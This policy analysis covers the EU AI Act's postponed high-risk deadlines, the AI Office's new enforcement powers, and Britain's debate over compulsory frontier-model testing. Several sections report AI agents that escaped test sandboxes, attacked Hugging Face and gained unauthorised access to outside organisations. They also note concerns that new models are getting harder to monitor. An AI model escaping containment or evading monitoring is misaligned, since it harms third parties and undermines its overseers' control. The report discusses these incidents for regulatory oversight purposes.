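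The Commission proposed that the rules begin some months after the standards were ready, and no later than December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for products. Businesses would not have known the starting date until shortly beforehand. In comments collected by the Council of the EU (2026), Ireland called fixed extensions essential for legal certainty. The final text adopts the proposal's latest dates as fixed starting dates, which gives companies both certainty and the longest delay the proposal allowed.

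### What changed and what did not

Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026, and Parliament and the member states approved it in June, according to Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the main high-risk rules would have begun.

| Duty | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for new general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
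| AI Office can enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models released before August 2025 must comply | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market, unchanged for new ones |
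| Ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The EU did not postpone any of the duties for frontier models. HaystackID's *Council Clears the AI Act Rewrite as the Enforcement Clock Keeps Ticking* says that providers who had hoped the package would loosen those rules "did not get their wish".

The delay for high-risk uses is in effect longer than the 16 months in the table. A system already on the market when the rules begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. Under the regulation, a company that has lawfully sold even one unit by then can continue to sell the same model. A company could therefore launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and sell it for years without meeting the new requirements, provided it did not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August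 2030 in any case. The postponement gives companies 16 more months to bring exempt tools for private employers to market, and an incentive not to improve those tools later.

This decision mostly harms people who apply for jobs and loans. The EU has kept its rules against possible catastrophes on schedule and postponed many of its protections against harms that already occur. The new ban on fake intimate images is an exception.

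The same law also gave the AI Office wider powers over products, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own model. Officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff. Before finding a violation, they must send the company their preliminary findings, and they must publish the final decision with the company's name and any penalty. The American government has published nothing comparable about its reviews of GPT-5.6 and Fable 5.

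### The AI Office's first four months

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information from model developers, evaluate models itself, order changes and impose fines. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Office can require access to a model and even its source code if the information it has is insufficient. Yicai reported that it can also have a model taken off the European market. None of these powers requires a company to get a licence before releasing a model.

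Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. For Anthropic, 3% would be about $2 billion at its third-quarter revenue rate, compared with $1 million for a violation in California. Suppose that holding back a new model costs a developer 5% of its revenue during the delay. The maximum fine would then equal the cost of a 219-day delay, and a developer that saw a one in ten chance of receiving it would have reason to accept about 22 more days of testing to avoid it. These assumptions are invented, but the calculation shows that the European penalty is large enough to affect a release schedule.

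The office has limited staff for the work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that 36 people worked in the office's evaluation unit shortly before the powers began. The office can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, and has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

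The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The requests went to more than 30 companies around the world and were mostly about safety and copyright, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their heavier duties.

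The agents that broke out of tests during the summer are a more difficult case. OpenAI's had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the first attack from a company's blog post. The Commission was in talks with both companies by the end of July, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In October the EU's AI Office sent them formal requests because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. The office asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies have changed since, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). The Commission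 also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Formal investigations may follow in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It has not announced a fine or an order to withdraw a model under these powers.

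It is unclear whether the Act covers the attacks. Under the text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. This exemption seems to cover the research model that most of the OpenAI agents ran on. It does not extend to "testing in real world conditions", but lawmakers meant that phrase to refer to planned trials, and an agent that escapes from a sandbox was not supposed to be in the real world.

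The Commission has two better arguments. First, some of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and if OpenAI had already released that model in Europe, the exemption for work before release would no longer apply. Second, people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment. The violation would then be a failure to assess and control a risk that the company should have known about, and the escape would only be evidence of that failure. OpenAI's warnings in May and June would matter in Brussels for the same reason they matter in California's lawsuit. But the attack took place three weeks before the office could fine anyone, which gives the companies another point to contest.

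Campaigners fear that the office will be too cautious. Uuk describes an open letter in which several organisations and the computer scientist Stuart Russell urge EU leaders to use every available power, including taking models off the market. They also warn that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. METR's October review of Anthropic supports this request, because METR's doubts about the company's monitoring came from material the public never saw.

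### Does the Act slow innovation?

The best-known cost estimates date from 2021, when the Act was still a draft. A study for the Commission led by the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, estimated that compliance for a high-risk system that cost €170,000 to build would cost about €29,000 a year, or 17% of the build cost. A company without a quality management system might also have to spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally favours light regulation of technology, used these figures to predict that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20%.

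Researchers from the Brussels think tank objected that the 17% applied only to high-risk systems, which they expected to be 5 to 15% of all AI systems, and only to companies that did none of the required work already. If a tenth of spending on AI goes to high-risk systems, a 17% surcharge on that tenth adds only 1.7% to total AI spending. But for a start-up whose only product screens job applicants, a six-figure bill before its first sale could determine whether it survives.

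These estimates don't cover the duties for frontier models, which lawmakers added later. Those duties probably cost the largest developers little compared with their revenue, because OpenAI and Anthropic already do much of the required work. The cost could be a larger share of revenue for Mistral, which has to do the same work but earns far less. There are no reliable figures for the cost to Mistral or to the largest developers.

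Critics also point to products that reached Europe late or not at all. In 2024 Meta withheld from Europe its new Llama models that could process images, blaming an "unpredictable" regulatory environment. Its dispute with regulators was mainly about using people's posts as training data, which falls under data protection law. Apple delayed its AI features for European iPhones until 2025, blaming the EU's competition rules for large platforms. Both decisions also came before the AI Act's duties for models began. They are therefore weak evidence against the Act, though reasonable evidence that European regulation as a whole can delay products.

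Most Europeans also could not use Claude Mythos, a more recent model. In May 2026 Commission officials planned a trip to San Francisco to ask Anthropic to make it available in the EU, according to Bloomberg Government's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Sharecast News (2026) reported that OpenAI had already offered the Commission access to its own cybersecurity model. The limits on Mythos came from Anthropic and later from the American government, not from European law.

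The critics' most serious argument is that the Act may keep companies from starting at all. An investor who finds the rules confusing may fund an American firm instead, and the European company that went unfunded would not appear on any list of delayed products. Such losses are real but very hard to measure. Europe was already far behind in building large models before the Act existed, so the gap alone does not show how much harm the Act did. A comparison with Britain, which chose not to pass a similar law, would also have to account for differences in capital, energy prices and talent.

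The postponement will provide some evidence of whether the high-risk rules are a major obstacle. If they are, European sales of hiring and credit tools should grow noticeably faster before December 2027 than after. But companies may also rush to launch products before the deadline to secure the exemption, which would make the rules look more harmful than they are.

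## Britain's dispute over mandatory testing

Britain left the European Union before the AI Act and has no law of its own for frontier models. It relies on the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models if their developers agree. In November 2026 a committee of MPs called for legal powers over these developers. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory testing because he thought Britain could lose access to the most advanced models, most of which come from American and Chinese companies.

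### Testing by agreement

Rishi Sunak's government founded the institute in 2023, the year Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety. The institute cannot require developers to provide their models, and at first some did not. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that in 2024 a committee of MPs asked the next government to name any developers that had refused, in breach of an agreement made at the summit.

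Cooperation has improved since then. The institute has tested models such as Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-6 Astra and, before its release, Mythos 5.2. Two OpenAI tools broke the institute's hardest hacking test in five hours (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). In 2025 the institute's testers attacked the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons, and OpenAI said it had strengthened them in response.

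Voluntary testing can also produce better tests than mandatory testing. A company that trusts the institute may give it access to an unfinished model, or a version without safeguards, and help it interpret the results, while one that is only obeying a law may provide the minimum.

But the institute's tests don't cover everything, and nobody has to act on the results. In May 2026 the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the Commons that the institute's pre-release analysis had not prevented Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, from producing over 3 million sexualised images. She asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. The minister replied that some of those images were already illegal and that the government would enforce the law, according to Westminster Brief. A legal right to test Grok would have helped only if the testers had looked for this fault and someone had the power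 to require xAI to fix it.

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies building the most powerful models. By December 2025 the technology minister did not expect a general AI bill in the next session of Parliament (Hersey, 2025, *UK govt more focused on specific legislation than an AI bill*). In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the Reuters reporter Sandle that Britain would consider regulating if voluntary testing no longer protected the public. In September, Narayan (2026) wrote to the committee's chair that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Breese (2026) wrote in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that ministers were struggling to agree on how far any rules should go.

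### What the committee asked for

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, chaired by Labour MP Liam Byrne, has eleven members from three parties. It opened its inquiry on 13 October by hearing former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. It then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

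The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, identifies ten gaps in Britain's safety framework and makes recommendations on each. Two of the gaps are that the government has no statutory power to obtain access to models and that companies' safety claims don't have to be independently verified. The committee praises the institute's work but points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or that a company will act when its own assessment differs from the institute's. A right of access would solve the first problem but would not make companies act on the institute's findings.

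The committee also objects that developers can release a model without first providing evidence that it is safe. Requiring that evidence would put the burden of proof on the company, but it is hard to decide how much is enough. Anthropic's risk report did not satisfy METR on misalignment, so a strict standard could keep every frontier model off the British market, while a loose one would mostly produce paperwork. The first item on the committee's list is the lack of any definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds, and it wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide them. Until ministers do, companies with a duty to prove safety would not know what they had to show.

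The committee wants stronger controls on how companies train, use and contain models before release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during this kind of work, so existing controls have a gap. But Britain could hardly inspect a test that an American company runs on American computers.

Mandatory incident reporting would be easier. In her September letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan what reporting duties applied to incidents like the Hugging Face attack and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. The business committee says Britain has no mandatory reporting.

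The committee also notes that the government has no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. If the institute found a dangerous fault, the developer could still release the model. With that power, the government could keep a model out of British products but could not stop people abroad from using it. The committee treats published weights as a separate gap because their release cannot be undone, and says that Chinese developers in particular are publishing more of them.

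The committee does not think testing rules alone would be enough. It suggests combining them with a general duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) had also called for immediate action, but mainly on existing harms, such as discrimination and fake sexual images. The Joint Committee complained that powerful developers can pass liability on to the weaker organisations that use their systems.

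### Trust as a condition of growth

The committee presents its proposals as a way to get more out of AI. It argues that Britain benefits only if people and businesses use the technology, and that they won't use it widely unless they trust it. It cites estimates that AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth. At the top of that range, the economy would gain £38 billion of extra output each year and be £400 billion larger after ten years. The bottom of the range implies roughly £12 billion and £120 billion.

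If a testing law left Britain permanently one month behind in using new models, annual output would be about £3 billion lower, at the top estimate. If there were no law and distrust reduced the gains from AI by a tenth, the loss would be about £4 billion after one year and £40 billion a year after ten. On these assumptions, a law that prevented the distrust would be well worth a month's delay.

The argument is weakest in assuming that a testing law would create that much trust. ChatGPT became popular without a British law, so many people will adopt a useful product before anyone has certified it. The argument is more convincing for hospitals, banks and public bodies, which have to answer for what their software does. Narayan agrees that trust matters, and told a parliamentary committee that Britain captures the opportunity of AI "only if people adopt it with trust", according to a UK Parliament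 transcript. He disagrees with Byrne about whether trust requires a law.

### The government's answer

For a few days it looked as though the government might be moving towards the committee's position. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, read MPs a letter from the AI Security Institute. The institute was highly uncertain but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Burnham proposed four principles: human control, transparency with rapid incident reporting, independent verification, and the use of AI for good. According to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, he said the independent experts might work inside the companies. Byrne replied that the principles echoed his committee's report, and asked whether companies would accept them, given that Anthropic had just removed much of an evaluator's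 evidence.

On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, said that developers should give independent researchers access to advanced models, including those with published weights, before commercial release. She compared this to safety assessments for aircraft and medicines. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), she also contrasted the institute's £80 million with annual world spending on AI of more than £2 trillion, which is over 25,000 times as much.

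Reynolds gave the government's answer the next day, in an interview with the BBC's Laura Kuenssberg. He said the difficulty would come if Britain took a legal step and "as a result of that, lost access to the frontier models". Constantin reports that Reynolds opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty, and thought no country could pass such a law on its own. Reynolds also said that having rules but no companies to regulate was as bad as having all the companies and no rules. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, reports him saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away.

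His position is compatible with Burnham's principles, because Burnham proposed them as the start of an international agreement. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports that Burnham offered at the United Nations in September to act as an "honest broker" for a single set of global standards, a few hours after President Trump told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in AI. Business Quarter reports that Burnham has kept open the option of protections at home before international talks finish.

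Narayan puts more weight on defence. "The risks have only grown, so testing is good but clearly insufficient," he said at Labour's conference in September, according to Stan (2026) in *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*. That remark was about what any testing can achieve. It did not concede that his August condition for regulating had been met, because in August he was discussing whether testing should stay voluntary.

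He has a good point about defence. Repaired software and strong access controls protect a hospital against every attacker, including one using a downloaded Chinese model that no British tester has seen. The need is also urgent. Burnham told MPs that Britain's cyber defence agency had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. But securing old equipment takes years, and protecting a population against a new pathogen is much harder. Stronger defences also give developers no reason to make their models safer.

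### Would a law drive the models away?

Reynolds's argument is strongest against a law meant to slow AI development, because Britain can't limit training runs in California or Beijing. But a testing law can apply to any model sold in Britain, wherever the developer is based. Byrne makes this point when he says Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in the country.

A company facing such terms would compare the cost of meeting them with the revenue it would lose by leaving. Suppose, for illustration, that Britain provides 3% of Anthropic's revenue, or about $2 billion a year at the third-quarter rate. Suppose also that the company launches six models a year, each reaches Britain 30 days late, and each delay reduces British revenue by 5% while it lasts. The delays would cost about $50 million a year. If inspections cost another $20 million, the total would be roughly 3.5% of the revenue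 lost by leaving, so the company would stay if money were the only consideration.

The calculation leaves out precedent. A company might accept a loss in Britain to discourage many other countries from writing their own tests. Its decision would also depend on the details of the law, since a duty to hand over the model's weights is far more alarming than a duty to let testers use the model.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google accepted the European Union's duties for frontier models, which is some evidence that regulation would not drive companies out of Britain. However, the EU has about 450 million people and Britain about 70 million, so a company would lose much more by leaving the EU. The EU's rules are also milder than the law Reynolds rejected, because they do not delay a launch. Britain would go further than others that already regulate if it required models to pass an independent test.

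Mandatory testing is more likely to delay Britain's access to a model than to block it, but even a delay could do harm. If British security teams had to wait a month for a model that attackers abroad could already use, the law would make the country less safe during that month. The government could largely avoid this by testing models before their worldwide launch, as the institute already does with some, and by letting vetted defenders use them during the test.

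Constantin, citing the Guardian, notes that officials have a narrower fear, that the institute could lose its early access to American models if Britain creates a new regulator. This is more plausible than a full withdrawal, because a company could stop sharing unreleased models without giving up any British customers.

Yet avoiding a British law does not guarantee that access. In September the White House reportedly asked developers to keep new models from the institute, then dropped the request within weeks, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times that cites the Telegraph. The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had also cut off British users' access. Britain had done nothing to provoke either decision.

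The same events show how easily the American government could retaliate if Britain did regulate. The White House has warned G20 members to keep their "hands off" new global rules, Stan reports. A statutory right of access would not help Britain much in such a dispute. Britain could refuse to let a company sell an untested model, but if the American government had forbidden the company to share it, British customers would go without it. The risk Reynolds describes comes more from the American government than from the companies' commercial interests.

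### What a smaller market can require

Some duties, such as incident reporting, carry little of this risk. Reporting does not delay a launch, and companies must already report certain incidents in Europe and California. Washington could hardly object to the principle, because Trump's own task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents with their models, according to The Straits Times. Britain could accept the same form and deadline as Europe.

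The government could also require independent tests of any model that a ministry or the National Health Service buys. This would affect fewer customers than a national law and apply where trust is hardest to earn, but it would not cover private use.

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Reynolds's remark about having nobody to regulate is not quite right. Britain could apply rules on internal deployment and containment to work done there. But Google might then move the work to California, leaving Britain with fewer researchers and no more control than it had before.

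In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie argues that Britain has "stronger safety standards for sandwiches than for AI models". He notes that most frontier companies have already accepted voluntary principles, agreed in Seoul, that could largely meet the need for model-level safety rules. A law based on those principles would mainly require companies to do what they have already promised. They may still resist it, because they can abandon a voluntary commitment more easily than a legal duty.

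A reserve power would be less confrontational. Parliament could give the institute a right of access that applies only when a company selling in Britain refuses to cooperate. Nothing would change for companies that already share their models, so they would have little reason to leave, and ministers would not have to write a new law during a dispute. The reserve power would not protect Britain against another request from the White House, and the institute would still need the committee's power to stop a release if a company ignored its findings.
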